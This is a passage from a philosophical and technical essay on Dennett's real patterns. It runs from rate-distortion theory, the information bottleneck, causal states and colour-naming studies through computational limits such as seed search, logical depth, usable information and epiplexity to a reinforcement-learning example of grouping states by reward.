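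A set is a sufficient statistic for x if this total is close to K(x), and the simplest such set is the minimal sufficient statistic. Its description is just long enough to capture all the regularity in x without recording any accidents. For frame A it is the set of all bar codes with 25 per cent noise, which is how Dennett's second observer describes the frame. That observer's attitude therefore has a justification that doesn't depend on taste.

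De Rooij and Vitányi tested the idea on a black-and-white picture of a cross, 64 pixels by 64, in which they had inverted 377 pixels. Since no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity, they used the output length of a compressor they had written. They searched for good copies with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies the best candidates so far. The noisy picture compressed to 3,179 bits. As the copies grew longer, their differences from the noisy picture fell steeply up to about 260 bits, then more slowly. The 260-bit copy differed from the clean cross at only three pixels. Longer copies were closer to the noisy picture but further from the clean one, because they reproduced some of the noise.

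The program found this point without using the clean cross. For each copy, it added the copy's length to the number of bits needed to pick out the noisy picture from all pictures equally far from that copy. The copy with three errors had the smallest total. For comparison, another method inverted every pixel that differed from at least five of its eight neighbours. This left 40 errors, nearly all along the edges of the cross, because a rule that uses only neighbouring pixels can't represent a long straight line.

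### When the curve is smooth

Their picture of a mouse, in shades of grey and with no added noise, had no such point. At the lowest rates the copies showed only light and dark areas. As the rate rose, the oval of the body appeared, then a hint of eyes, then better eyes and paws, and later changes were subtler. By the same test, the only description that captured all the regularity was the picture itself, at 7,995 bits. More than half of that information could be removed before the quality became much worse, but nothing in the data marked a place to stop. The right tolerance therefore depends on what the viewer wants to see, and it is lower for the paws than for the outline alone.

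A sharp drop requires a gap between levels of structure, where a short description removes many errors at once and slightly longer ones remove few more. The bars in frame A meet this condition because the remaining detail is random. A photograph with detail at every scale doesn't, and neither does pure noise. If the data come from independent random draws, the curve for a single string will very probably lie close to Shannon's smooth curve, which is 1 − h(D) for coin tosses.

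Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that the rate-distortion curve of a single string can have almost any shape that obeys a few general constraints. In one example, the distortion falls from one third to one sixth near a single description length. For a string of a million bits, descriptions slightly shorter than about 82,000 bits leave about 333,000 errors, while slightly longer ones leave half as many. The theorem allows deviations on the order of √(n log n), which are small for a million bits but too large for the theorem to be much use for a frame of 900 dots.

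A curve may also have several drops. In Jones and Brown's case, suppose that Brown's extra rule for frame E takes 200 bits and is useless unless sent in full. Using those 200 bits to list exceptions to Jones's pattern would reduce the error rate from 33 to about 19 per cent, whereas sending the complete rule would reduce it to 5 per cent. The curve then has one drop at the bar code and another at Brown's rule, and the data support both men's tolerances.

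The evidence for a drop is also stronger than the evidence against one. A compressor can show that a short description exists, but its failure to find one doesn't prove that none exists. A better program might find one, as could happen with the pseudo-random static of frame F. Compressors also have biases. De Rooij and Vitányi's made the coarsest copies of the mouse rectangular, though they saw no reason why a circle should count as more complex than a rectangle. When they added noise to the mouse, their test chose a simpler copy than the best one, which they attributed to the compressor. Some of the discarded structure was still faintly visible in the difference between the two pictures.

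Even a clear drop depends on the choice of distortion measure. Someone who cares only whether a frame has more black dots than white can ignore the bars in frame A without making any mistake. The drop shows where regularity ends and accident begins for a given kind of error, though McAllister would deny that this separates the real patterns from the rest.

### Tolerance set by the cost of mistakes

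For living things, some mistakes do more harm than others. Mistaking a tiger for a bush is more dangerous than mistaking a bush for a tiger, and mistaking a tiger for a lion may do no harm. In *The evolution of lossy compression*, Marzen and DeDeo (2015) use the harm each mistake does as the distortion measure and ask how much an organism must keep track of as its world becomes more complicated.

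Their simulated environments have N equally likely states. Each way of mistaking one state for another has its own penalty, drawn at random from an exponential distribution or from a log-normal one, in which very large penalties are more common. Perceiving a state correctly carries no penalty. For each environment, they calculated the internal code that stores the fewest bits while keeping the average penalty below a limit. They set this limit at 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent of the average penalty for guessing at random. (With two states and a penalty of 1 per mistake, the problem is the same as sending coin tosses, and the answer is again 1 − h(D).)

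At the 1 per cent limit, the best code reduced hundreds of states to a few dozen effective categories. The number of bits levelled off as N grew, and Marzen and DeDeo proved that, for exponential costs, it never needs to exceed 6.6 bits at the 1 per cent limit or 10 bits at the 0.1 per cent limit. With such costs, about one random confusion in a hundred has a cost below 1 per cent of the average. About a hundredth of all states are therefore harmless substitutes for any given state, however many states there are, and narrowing the possibilities to that fraction takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. The simulated codes needed considerably fewer bits than this upper bound.

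The result changes if every confusion causes at least a minimum distortion, d_min. An organism that accepts an average distortion above d_min can still manage with a fixed number of categories. To stay below d_min, it runs out of states it can confuse harmlessly, and the number of bits it needs grows with the logarithm of N, the number of environmental states. At half of d_min, the number of categories grows at least as fast as the square root of N, so an environment with a hundred times as many states requires at least about ten times as many categories.

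From this, Marzen and DeDeo predict that evolution in an increasingly complex world will push organisms towards a tolerance near d_min. Greater accuracy takes more resources with every new state, while lower accuracy leaves room for a competitor to do better. Such organisms would barely be able to make the least important distinctions in their environment. Similarly, people with a growing circle of acquaintances would barely be able to tell the least important ones apart.

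These simulations calculate ideal codes for invented penalties for errors and don't model evolution. Marzen and DeDeo only suggest how a laboratory might test the prediction on people. The fixed number of categories also depends on the assumption that harmless substitutes remain a constant share of all states as new ones appear. If most new states were dangerous to confuse with any existing one, even a tolerant organism would need more categories, because it would have to recognise more patterns to stay within the same noise tolerance.

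## Relevance measured by the information bottleneck

Rate-distortion theory needs a distortion measure, but often nobody can write one down. *The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) gives speech as an example. A transcript takes far fewer bits than a recording and keeps all the words, yet nobody knows exactly which features of the sound a listener needs to recover them. It is easier to say what the listener wants to know, which might be the words or who is speaking. These depend on different features of the same recording.

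The information bottleneck starts from this choice. X is the data, and Y is the relevance variable, the quantity that a compressed description must still predict. The description T puts each value of X into a group, either with certainty or with some probability. The best T minimises

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y).

I(X;T) is the number of bits T contains about the data, and I(T;Y) is the number it contains about the relevance variable. β sets how many bits of description the observer will accept to gain one bit about Y. At β = 0 the best description puts everything into one group. This remains the best choice at least until β passes 1, because T can't contain more information about Y than it contains about X. As β grows further, the best description makes finer and finer distinctions. The method assumes that the observer knows how often each value of X occurs with each value of Y.

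### Four types of cloud

Suppose that four types of cloud are equally common, and that rain follows them with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. Naming a cloud's type takes 2 bits and gives 0.405 bits of information about rain. A forecaster who wants only two labels can group type 1 with type 2, and type 3 with type 4. Rain follows the first label with probability 0.85 and the second with probability 0.15. Naming the label takes 1 bit and gives 1 − h(0.15) = 0.390 bits about rain, where h is the binary entropy. The two labels therefore keep 96 per cent of the information about rain while using half as many bits.

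A sailor looking at the same clouds wants to know whether the wind will be westerly. For types 1 to 4 the probabilities are 0.9, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.1. There are three ways to sort the clouds into pairs:

| Pairs | Bits about rain | Bits about wind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 with 2, 3 with 4 | 0.390 | 0.007 |
| 1 with 3, 2 with 4 | 0.007 | 0.390 |
| 1 with 4, 2 with 3 | 0 | 0 |

The forecaster's labels are almost useless to the sailor, although each uses two labels and loses the same amount of information about what they want to predict. Like Jones and Brown, they can agree on every number in the table and still use different groups.

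### A distortion measure nobody had to choose

For a given β, Tishby and colleagues find the groups by starting with arbitrary ones and repeating three steps:

1. Assign each cloud type x to each group t with probability proportional to p(t) × 2^(−β D(x,t)), where p(t) is the group's share of all clouds.
2. Add up the assignments to get each group's new share.
3. Recalculate each group's chance of rain as the weighted average of its members' chances.

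D(x,t) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the group's forecast fits the cloud type:

D(x,t) = Σ p(y|x) log₂ [p(y|x) / p(y|t)], summed over the values y of Y.

Type 2, with a 0.8 chance of rain, has a divergence of 0.013 bits from the group with a 0.85 chance and 1.51 bits from the group with a 0.15 chance. Even at β = 5, step 1 puts type 2 in the drier group less than 1 per cent of the time.

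This divergence measures distortion, as the count of wrong dots did for frame A, but Tishby and colleagues derive it from the choice of Y instead of assuming it. For the forecaster's pairs it averages 0.0144 bits, which is exactly the information about rain that the pairing loses. In general, the average equals I(X;Y) − I(T;Y). Since I(X;Y) is fixed, keeping as much information about Y as possible is the same as making the average distortion as small as possible. The bottleneck is therefore rate-distortion theory with a distortion measure derived from the relevance variable.

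Rate-distortion theory usually starts with a fixed list of possible copies, whereas in the bottleneck each group's forecast changes as its members change. The three steps always converge, but the result may not be the best answer. If they start with every cloud equally likely to be in either group, both groups forecast a 50 per cent chance of rain, and repeating the steps changes nothing.

### Where new groups appear

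As β rises slowly from zero, new groups appear at particular values. For a target with two equally likely outcomes, such as rain or no rain here, the single group becomes unstable when β reaches 1 divided by the average of (2p − 1)², where p is each type's chance of rain. The average for the four cloud types is 0.5, so the critical value is 2. Just above it the two groups overlap heavily, but by β = 3 the rainier group contains about 98 per cent of type 1 clouds and 94 per cent of type 2. Each pair stays together until β reaches about 50. Splitting the pairs adds a whole bit to the description but only 0.014 bits of information about rain, so only an observer who values accuracy very highly will do it.

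Tishby and colleagues describe such splits as phase transitions, by analogy with sudden changes of state in physics. Wu and Fischer (2020), in *Phase Transitions for the Information Bottleneck in Representation Learning*, derived a condition for when these transitions happen and showed that the transitions correspond to learning new classes. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, their theory predicted when a model would start to learn each new class as β rose.

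The critical values make the levels of description partly independent of the user. A forecaster can choose any β from 3 to nearly 50 and get practically the same two groups, so people with very different tolerances will agree on the grouping. The wide gap between critical values has the same significance as the sharp drop in errors that de Rooij and Vitányi found for the noisy cross.

But the gap exists only relative to a target. The wind probabilities are the same four numbers in another order, so the sailor's critical values are also 2 and about 50, but the cloud types are grouped differently between those values. The critical values also depend on how common each type is. If types 1 and 4 made up 90 per cent of all clouds, split equally, and types 2 and 3 shared the rest, the first split would come at about 1.6 instead of 2. The frequencies in any one place are facts about its weather,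 but someone has to decide which place the forecasts are for.

### Grouping pasts by their futures

One way to avoid choosing a target might be to predict the future of whatever one is already observing. Computational mechanics, a theory of patterns in sequences of data, takes this approach. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, say that its ultimate goal is to find the patterns intrinsic to a process without assuming anything about its structure in advance. They put two histories in the same group, called a causal state, if and only if both give the same probabilities for every possible future.

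In *Optimal Causal Inference*, Crutchfield and Ellison (2007) use the example of a process that prints 0s and 1s with equal probability, except that after a 0 it always prints a 1. Only the last symbol matters for prediction, so there are two causal states, one for histories that end in 0 and one for histories that end in 1. Remembering the state takes 0.92 bits on average, a quantity called the statistical complexity. The last three symbols contain 2.25 bits, so 59 per cent of that information does not help predict what comes next.

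In the uniqueness theorem that bears on Ella's case, causal states are the smallest model that predicts best. Shalizi and Crutchfield first proved the theorem in their 1999 paper, which a journal published in 2001.

As far as they know, Dennett was the first to make predictors that tolerate error central to an explicit account of what patterns are. They criticize his account for lacking mathematical detail and for concerning a single configuration, whereas noise brings in probabilities, which they think belong to ensembles. Coin tossing, the ensemble behind frame F, has only one causal state and a statistical complexity of zero, because no history helps predict the next toss.

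In *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases*, Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000) connect this grouping to the bottleneck. As β grows without limit, the bottleneck should group two inputs only if they give exactly the same probabilities for Y. The philosopher Wesley Salmon had already proposed essentially the same grouping in his work on scientific explanation. Shalizi and Crutchfield call the choice of β ad hoc. They recommend the bottleneck for practical compression but prefer causal states for representing the structure of a natural process.

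Still and colleagues proved the corresponding result for sequences, with the past as X and the future as Y. Their parameter λ, which equals 1/β, is the number of bits of prediction an observer will give up to save one bit of memory. As λ falls towards zero, the bottleneck's groups become the causal states. The proof requires λ to stay above zero, so that memory still carries a small penalty. If λ is exactly zero, an observer who needlessly remembers the last two symbols does as well as one who remembers only the last.

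Causal states therefore set the observer's tolerance to zero, which can mean little or no compression. The four cloud types have four different chances of rain, so the same rule puts each in its own group and compresses nothing. It would also separate two types with rain probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8999, a difference too small to matter to a forecaster.

Some processes have no convenient level of compression at which to stop. For the repeating sequence 0011, Still and colleagues found that each bit of memory saved loses one bit of predictive information. Another of their processes tosses a coin twice and then prints a symbol that records whether the two results differed. The complete model needs eight states to predict two future symbols from three past ones. The best four-state model is a third of the size and keeps half the predictive information.

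An observer with limited data also has to set a tolerance above zero, because chance differences between histories look like extra states. Still and colleagues subtract from the score a correction that grows with the number of states and shrinks with the number of observations. With 100 symbols from the process that never prints two 0s in a row, the correction is about 0.023 bits per state, and the corrected score gives the right number of states, two. In the cloud example, a forecaster using the same correction needs roughly a hundred observations before four separate types score higher than two pairs.

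Using the future as the target still requires choosing which quantities to predict. Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate?*, apply causal states to physics and accept that observers choose which quantities to measure. Once observers have chosen, the system's dynamics determine which states predict those quantities best. Predicting the local densities in a fluid takes finer states than predicting its overall averages, and both descriptions can be accurate because they predict different quantities. Rizi (2026), in *What is emergence, after all?*, also treats higher-level descriptions as compressions that keep the information needed for prediction, and says that no universal method identifies the right large-scale variables.

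### Colour words

Colour vocabularies provide evidence from real observers. Languages divide the same range of colours among different numbers of words and put the boundaries in different places. In *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (2018), Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues tested whether these vocabularies are good bottleneck descriptions. They used data from American English and from the World Color Survey, in which speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialised societies named 330 colour chips.

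In their model, a speaker's blurred impression of a chip is represented by a bell curve around the chip's position in a standard space of perceived colours. The speaker chooses a word, and the listener uses it to reconstruct the impression. The word corresponds to T, and the relevance variable is the colour the speaker is thinking of. A vocabulary is complex if its words carry many bits about the speaker's impressions, and accurate if they carry many bits about the colour.

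For each language, Zaslavsky and colleagues found the β at which the real vocabulary came closest to the best possible one. The average shortfall was 0.18 on their scale of accuracy, compared with 0.70 for an earlier account that measures complexity by the number of common colour words. They also scored how much each real vocabulary differed from the ideal one, and the average was 0.18 for the bottleneck and 0.47 for the earlier account. They calculated these averages from languages they had not used to estimate how often speakers need each colour.

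*Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution* (2018) reports that small changes in β account for much of the variation between languages. For the clouds, by contrast, β could change more than tenfold without affecting the groups. If slightly different trade-offs give different colour vocabularies, the bottleneck can explain why languages draw similar boundaries without implying there is one correct number of colour words.

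The evidence about what speakers need to talk about is weaker. The model requires the probability that a speaker will want to mention each colour, and Zaslavsky and colleagues estimated it from the naming data themselves, averaged over languages. Leaving a language out of the estimate keeps the model from being fitted to that language's own data, but the estimate still comes from other languages' colour words. An independent record of which colours people mention would allow a stricter test. Edward Gibson and colleagues argued in 2017 that communicative need shapes colour naming. Zaslavsky and colleagues replied in *Color naming reflects both perceptual structure and communicative need* (2018) that the structure of perception matters too.

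The researchers also chose the relevance variable. *Pareto-Optimal Clustering with the Primal Deterministic Information Bottleneck* instead groups colours to best identify objects in photographs, such as apples and bananas, from their average colour. This recovered some familiar colour classes, but the paper reports shortcomings in the method. The close fit for perceived colour therefore supports both the bottleneck principle and the choice of relevance variable, which are hard to test separately.

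Treating a language as one code shared by all its speakers is a further simplification. *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed* reports that Hadza speakers named only about half of 23 colour samples on average, and that each sample received about eight different names across speakers. No speaker had words for all the colour categories common in the world's languages, though most of the groups of colours they named fell within one of those categories. The bottleneck model allows a speaker to name the same colour differently on different occasions. But averaging over speakers, as the World Color Survey analysis does, can make disagreement between people look like uncertainty in one speaker.

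Efficient colour naming may also reveal little about specifically human interests. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of networks to play a colour-discrimination game. The networks developed vocabularies that balanced accuracy and complexity much as human ones do. This result depended on the networks using separate symbols rather than a continuous signal, so the researchers attribute the efficiency to discrete communication in general.

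Researchers also debate how languages reach this efficiency. Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023), in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, obtained efficient and human-like vocabularies from networks that communicated and passed their words on to new learners. A 2025 study, *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity*, adds success at a task to the two quantities in the bottleneck. In the study, a speaker network sees a colour through random noise and sends a signal to a listener, and the resulting vocabularies are compared with human and ideal ones. Treating usefulness as a separate quantity matters because a speaker can convey a colour accurately even when the listener has no use for the distinction.

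## Limits on computation

Rate-distortion theory and the information bottleneck give the length of the best description without limiting the computation needed to find it or turn it back into data. An observer with limited time, memory or range of models may therefore be unable to find or use a short description even when one exists.

### The seed behind frame F

Frame F looks like static, but it isn't random in Chaitin's sense. Dennett's program chose which dots to flip with a pseudo-random number generator, a routine that calculates a long, random-looking series from a starting number called the seed. In a footnote, Dennett points out that anyone with a description of his generator could reproduce the series exactly.

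One simple kind of generator multiplies the previous number by a constant, adds a second constant and keeps the last 32 binary digits of the result. The two constants and a 32-bit seed take 96 bits, and the instructions for using them might take a few hundred more. An exact description of frame F could therefore be shorter than 900 bits, and for a larger picture the reduction would be far greater. So by Dennett's definition frame F may well contain a real pattern, though that pattern is not bar code. A seed could likewise replace the 730 bits of exceptions in frame A.

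Someone who knows the printing program but not the seed can try all 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, possible 32-bit seeds and compare each output with the frame. About half of the wrong seeds will fail at the first dot. At ten million seeds a second, the search takes about seven minutes. A match would be conclusive, since the chance that any wrong seed reproduces all 900 dots is about 1 in 2^868. The person could then bet on further dots and win every time.

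A 256-bit seed makes the description only 224 bits longer but raises the number of possible seeds to about 10^77. A computer that tested a billion billion seeds a second would need about 4 × 10^51 years to try them all. Someone who had the seed could still print the frame almost instantly.

A long seed gives this protection only if there is no shortcut for predicting the generator's output. The Mersenne Twister, a widely used generator, has 19,937 bits of internal state, but anyone with 624 successive outputs can work out the state by simple algebra. Cryptographers design generators to resist every such attack, though nobody has proved that any generator does.

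Dennett thinks there is something self-contradictory about an "indiscernible pattern". He has in mind the bar code in frame F, which the noise has wiped out. The seed is a harder case for him because nobody can see it in the dots, yet it shortens the description.

### Finding a description and running it

Frame F can be very hard to compress but is always easy to decompress. The Game of Life is the reverse, because its rule takes a few lines to state, but working out the chess-playing machine's next move cell by cell takes about 10^18 applications of that rule.

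A description can also be fast to use but far too long to store. Gauvrit, Zenil and Tegnér (2015), in *The Information-theoretic and Algorithmic Approach to Human, Animal and Artificial Cognition*, imagine a table with a reply to every possible remark in a conversation. Looking up a reply takes almost no time, but the table wouldn't fit in the observable universe, even for conversations of modest length. They conclude that the mind must compress what it knows, and that the work of decompression also matters.

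Time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity puts a limit on that work. For a string x and a time limit t, it is

K^t(x) = min |q|, over programs q that output x within t(|x|) steps,

where |q| is the length of the program and t(|x|) is the number of steps allowed for a string as long as x. Raising the limit can only lower K^t or leave it unchanged, and with enough time it equals ordinary Kolmogorov complexity. If the only short program for some late position in Life is a slow one, K^t will be high under a strict limit and drop once the limit allows that program to finish. For frame F, K^t is low under almost any limit, because the generator runs fast. This is true even with a 256-bit seed that nobody can find.

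Logical depth, which the physicist Charles Bennett introduced in 1988, measures running time instead of length. It is the time taken by the fastest program that outputs x and is at most s bits longer than the shortest:

depth_s(x) = min time(q), over programs q that output x with |q| ≤ K(x) + s.

The allowance s keeps the result from depending on a saving of one or two bits. True static is shallow because the shortest way to produce it is to print it. A strip of bars is shallow because a fast loop prints it. A string is deep if every nearly shortest program for it has to run for a long time. A crowded Life position after a trillion ticks may be deep, whereas a lone glider after 4,000 ticks is shallow because simple arithmetic gives its position. (Ladyman and the philosopher Don Ross later used logical depth in their own account of real patterns.)

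By this measure too, frame F is shallow whether its seed has 32 bits or 256. Neither time-bounded complexity nor logical depth includes the computation needed to find the program. A blind search through all k-bit programs has to try about 2^k of them, so a 256-bit description may be infeasible to find even if it would replace a million bits of data. People don't search blindly, however. They see the bars in frame A at a glance because, as Dennett notes, the human visual system has built-in detectors for edges and brightness.

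### Usable information

A more direct way to represent a bounded observer is to list the predictions that the observer is able to make. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, call such a list a predictive family, V. Each member f of the family takes an observation x and gives a probability for each value of the target Y. The observer's remaining uncertainty is the lowest average surprise that any member achieves:

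H_V(Y|X) = min over f in V of the average of log₂ [1 / f[x](y)].

H_V(Y|∅) is the same quantity when the observer receives no observation. The usable information that X gives about Y is the difference:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X).

Xu and colleagues also require that the observer can always ignore x, so observing x never makes the best average prediction worse. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information.

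Suppose an observer must predict the colour of a dot in a clean bar code from its column number, which runs from 0 to 89. The observer can use only a single cut-off, with one probability of black below it and another above it. The best cut-off separates the first ten columns, which are all black, from the other eighty, which are half black and half white. If someone divides each column number by 20 and gives the observer the remainder, a cut-off between 9 and 10 predicts every dot.

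| What the observer receives | Shannon information about colour | Usable information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Column number | 0.99 bits | 0.10 bits |
| Remainder after division by 20 | 0.99 bits | 0.99 bits |

Shannon's figure doesn't change because the column number already determines the colour. In general, no processing step t can raise it:

I(t(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y).

This theorem, the data processing inequality, assumes an observer who could have carried out the step unaided. If a bounded observer can't, its predictions improve when someone else does the division.

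Xu and colleagues make the same point with encrypted messages. If V is a set of ordinary language-processing functions, it can get almost no information from the encrypted text but a good deal from the decrypted text. They describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) gives a better description, in which processing makes existing information more usable without creating any, and the inequality still holds for Shannon's measure. Similarly, according to *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), a neural network's internal representation may contain plenty of information about something in a form too complicated for a given model to use.

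Usable information also depends on direction. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from their product is believed to be very hard. An observer limited to fast methods therefore gets far more usable information about the product from the primes than about the primes from the product, although Shannon's mutual information is the same in both directions.

Usable information is an average, and *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that its value for a single case can be negative. In frame A, someone who relies on bar code gives the true colour of an unflipped dot a probability of 0.75 instead of 0.5, a gain of log₂(0.75/0.5), or 0.585 bits. For a flipped dot, they give the true colour a probability of 0.25, a loss of 1 bit. The average is 0.75 × 0.585 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.19 bits per dot, which is the mutual information between bar code and dot.

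But the formula uses the best model in V without counting the work of finding it. If V contains a model with the secret key written into it, the coded messages count as fully usable, even if nobody can tell which model that is. Whoever chooses V must therefore judge which models the observer could find.

### Learnable structure and apparent randomness

Usable information doesn't show how much an observer had to learn to make good predictions. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, separate what a time-limited observer can learn from what looks random to that observer. They start from the two-part description that Gładziejewski uses, a model plus the corrections to it, but admit only models that run within a time limit T. Such a model P must be able to give the probability of any data x, and to generate samples, in at most T steps. The best one is

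P* = the program that minimises |P| + average of log₂ [1 / P(X)].

Epiplexity, S_T, short for epistemic complexity, is the length of P*. Time-bounded entropy, H_T, is the average number of bits needed to specify the data once the observer has P*. For pictures like frame A, the epiplexity would be the few dozen bits that describe a noisy bar code, and the time-bounded entropy about 730 bits. Pure static has high entropy and almost no epiplexity, while clean stripes have little of either.

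On this account, pseudo-random data count as noise. Finzi and colleagues prove that if a generator passes every polynomial-time test (one whose number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length), its outputs have nearly the maximum time-bounded entropy and almost constant epiplexity. If the seeds are 256 bits long and the outputs a million bits, the outputs' Shannon entropy is at most 256 bits, but their time-bounded entropy for a polynomial-time observer is nearly a million bits.

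The theorem assumes that such generators exist and that the seed is random. For one picture with a fixed seed, the best program under the definition would contain the seed, and the picture would no longer count as random, even if nobody could find that program. So for a single picture, the definition still ignores how much computation it takes to find a description.

The practical estimates include the computation needed to train a neural network. The simpler method has the network predict each piece of data before training on it, then adds up how many more bits the network needed at each stage than the finished network would have needed. The sum is near zero for random data, because the predictions never improve, and small for simple data, because the predictions improve at once. A large sum means that the network kept learning for a long time. A second method, which trains one network to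 imitate another, is more rigorous but two to ten times slower. The simpler method usually gives estimates several times larger, though the two rank datasets similarly. Both methods search only among neural networks, so a better kind of program could change the results.

Finzi and colleagues tested the measure on elementary cellular automata, one-dimensional relatives of Life in which a cell's next state depends on itself and its two neighbours. They started with random rows of 64 cells, applied one rule 48 times and trained networks to predict the final row from the first. Each dataset had 100 million tokens, the units that the network reads. The first row completely determines the last, so Shannon's entropy for the last row given the first is zero under every rule. The networks' results differed greatly:

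| Rule | Behaviour | Apparent randomness | Learnable structure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | Periodic | Low | Low |
| 30 | Chaotic | Maximal | None |
| 54 | Moving, colliding shapes | Medium | High |

Finzi and colleagues also trained networks on chess games written in two orders. When the moves came first, the network could work out the final board by following them. When the board came first, the network had to predict the moves that led to it. This second order looked more random but also had higher epiplexity. Networks trained on it did about as well at chess puzzles and significantly better at judging which side was ahead. This fits the idea that they had learned more about chess positions, though the researchers warn that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee success at any particular task.

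Researchers estimated that, with a budget of 6 × 10^18 arithmetic operations, neural networks could learn more structure from web text than from chess games, and more from chess games than from small photographs. Over 99 per cent of the information in the photographs was effectively random for the networks, mostly because exact pixel values are unpredictable.

### Whether more computation only adds patterns

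More computation often turns apparent noise into a pattern, as in the search for a 32-bit seed. Finzi and colleagues created a small version of that search by applying rule 30 four times to rows of 32 cells and hiding some of the starting cells from the network. With h cells hidden, the network eventually reached the best possible result, an uncertainty of h bits, but the computation required grew exponentially with h, as expected if the network was trying all 2^h possibilities and rejecting those that didn't fit. In the chess experiment, the extra structure in the harder order appeared only with larger computing budgets.

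For most data, they expect epiplexity, the amount of learnable structure, to rise and apparent randomness to fall as the computing budget grows. The rise is slow. With the typical scaling figures they use for language models, ten times the computation gives about 1.5 times the epiplexity when the budget is small. For a fixed dataset, estimated epiplexity eventually levels off.

Rule 54 gave the opposite result. One type of network predicted the final row directly, while another, the looped network, could first write out the rows in between. With small computing budgets, the direct network gave the shorter total description, and its epiplexity grew as computation increased. Above a certain budget, the looped network did better, and both the total description length and the epiplexity dropped sharply. Finzi and colleagues think the direct network had probably learned the moving shapes and their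 collisions, while the looped network had enough computation to apply the simple rule step by step. They expect, but haven't proved, that the same happens in Life, where a slower observer has to learn about gliders and a faster one can apply the rule.

The pattern is still in the data after epiplexity drops. A program that finishes within a short time limit also finishes within a longer one, so the faster observer can use every description available to the slower one. Raising the limit therefore can't lengthen the shortest total description, but it can shrink the model part of that description. The moving shapes in rule 54 still allow a description shorter than the bit map, and they still support predictions, but the faster observer can predict without them. More computation can therefore only add to the patterns that an observer could use, but it can remove patterns from the observer's best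 model.

This kind of replacement also requires a simple rule and an exact starting position. In rule 54, the network had enough data and time to recover both. Finzi and colleagues think such cases are uncommon. For natural data at ordinary computing budgets, they expect more computation to reveal more structure. Simulating the laws of physics might in principle give a much simpler model of photographs or text, but they think no physically realisable observer could do the computation. A far more capable observer might also keep gliders or beliefs if it had other uses for them.

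### What a physically possible device could compute

It seems more natural to say that the pattern in frame F was there all along, and that faster computers let people find it, than to say that it became real when computers became fast enough. Someone testing one seed a minute by hand would need about 8,000 years to try all the 32-bit seeds. If a pattern were real only when a particular observer could compute it, what is real would depend on the observer's equipment.

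Tying reality to what some physically possible device could compute avoids this, because the limits of physics are the same for everyone. *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (Li, 2026) argues that any physical agent has finite memory, finite computing speed and a finite connection to its surroundings. It also cites Landauer's principle, by which erasing one bit releases at least k_B T ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. If each trial erased one bit, trying every 256-bit seed would release about 3 × 10^56 joules, nearly three trillion times the energy the Sun gives off in its lifetime.

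These figures don't set an exact limit. A colder machine would release less heat, and a reversible one could in principle avoid erasing most bits. A quantum computer would need only about the square root of the number of trials, or 3 × 10^38, but at a billion billion trials a second it would still take more than ten trillion years. The search is therefore physically hopeless in practice, but physics doesn't fix the point at which a pattern would stop being real.

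The physical limit also depends on whether the device has to find the description or only run it. If it only has to run the description, frame F passes easily with a 256-bit seed, because the computer that printed the frame did that. The limit would then exclude only patterns whose descriptions take too long to run or too much space to store. If the device has to find the description from the dots alone, frame F fails, even though the person who chose the seed can predict every further dot. A pattern that supports perfect predictions would then not be real, which is hard to accept for anyone who follows Dennett in judging patterns by the bets people can win with them.

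The requirement to find the description is also hard to state for a single frame, because some physically possible device could always find it by happening to try the right seed first. To exclude lucky guesses, the test would have to require reliable success across many frames with different seeds. Someone would then have to choose which frames count and how often the device must succeed, and the 900 dots of frame F don't determine either choice.

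## Interests as rewards in reinforcement learning

In William Wimsatt's example, a bird that eats insects has to keep track of individual insects, but an anteater does not. If one ant moves a few centimetres, a bird that was about to peck at it misses its meal, while an anteater that licks up 5,000 ants from the same ground loses at most one of them. Dennett adds that "ant" is a mass term for the anteater, like "soup", whereas the bird deals with insects it could count.

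Reinforcement learning makes this explanation exact. In this branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward, and the reward represents the agent's interests. Marzen and DeDeo drew the penalty for each confusion at random, but in reinforcement learning the penalties follow from the rewards and the consequences of the agent's actions.

### Four patches of ground

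The standard model is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability T(s,a,s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward R(s,a) for taking that action, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The discount factor sets how much later rewards count, because a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The value of a state under a policy π, written V^π(s), is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from there on. The value of taking action a first and then following π is

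Q^π(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ T(s,a,s′) V^π(s′), summed over the next states s′.

Suppose an animal settles permanently on one of four patches of ground. Let x be 1 if the patch has ants and 0 if it doesn't, and let y do the same for berries. Neither ever changes. The animal receives a reward of x + 0.05y each day, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. A constant daily reward r then has the value r(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …), which is 10r.

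| Patch | Value if the reward is x + 0.05y | Value if the reward is y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ants and berries | 10.5 | 10 |
| Ants only | 10 | 0 |
| Berries only | 0.5 | 10 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

With the first reward, ants change the value of a patch by 10 and berries change it by 0.5. An animal that tolerates an error of 0.5 can therefore ignore berries and sort the patches into two groups, with ants and without. Any tolerance from 0.5 up to 9.5 gives the same two groups. If the reward is y alone, the animal has to notice berries and can ignore ants without any error.

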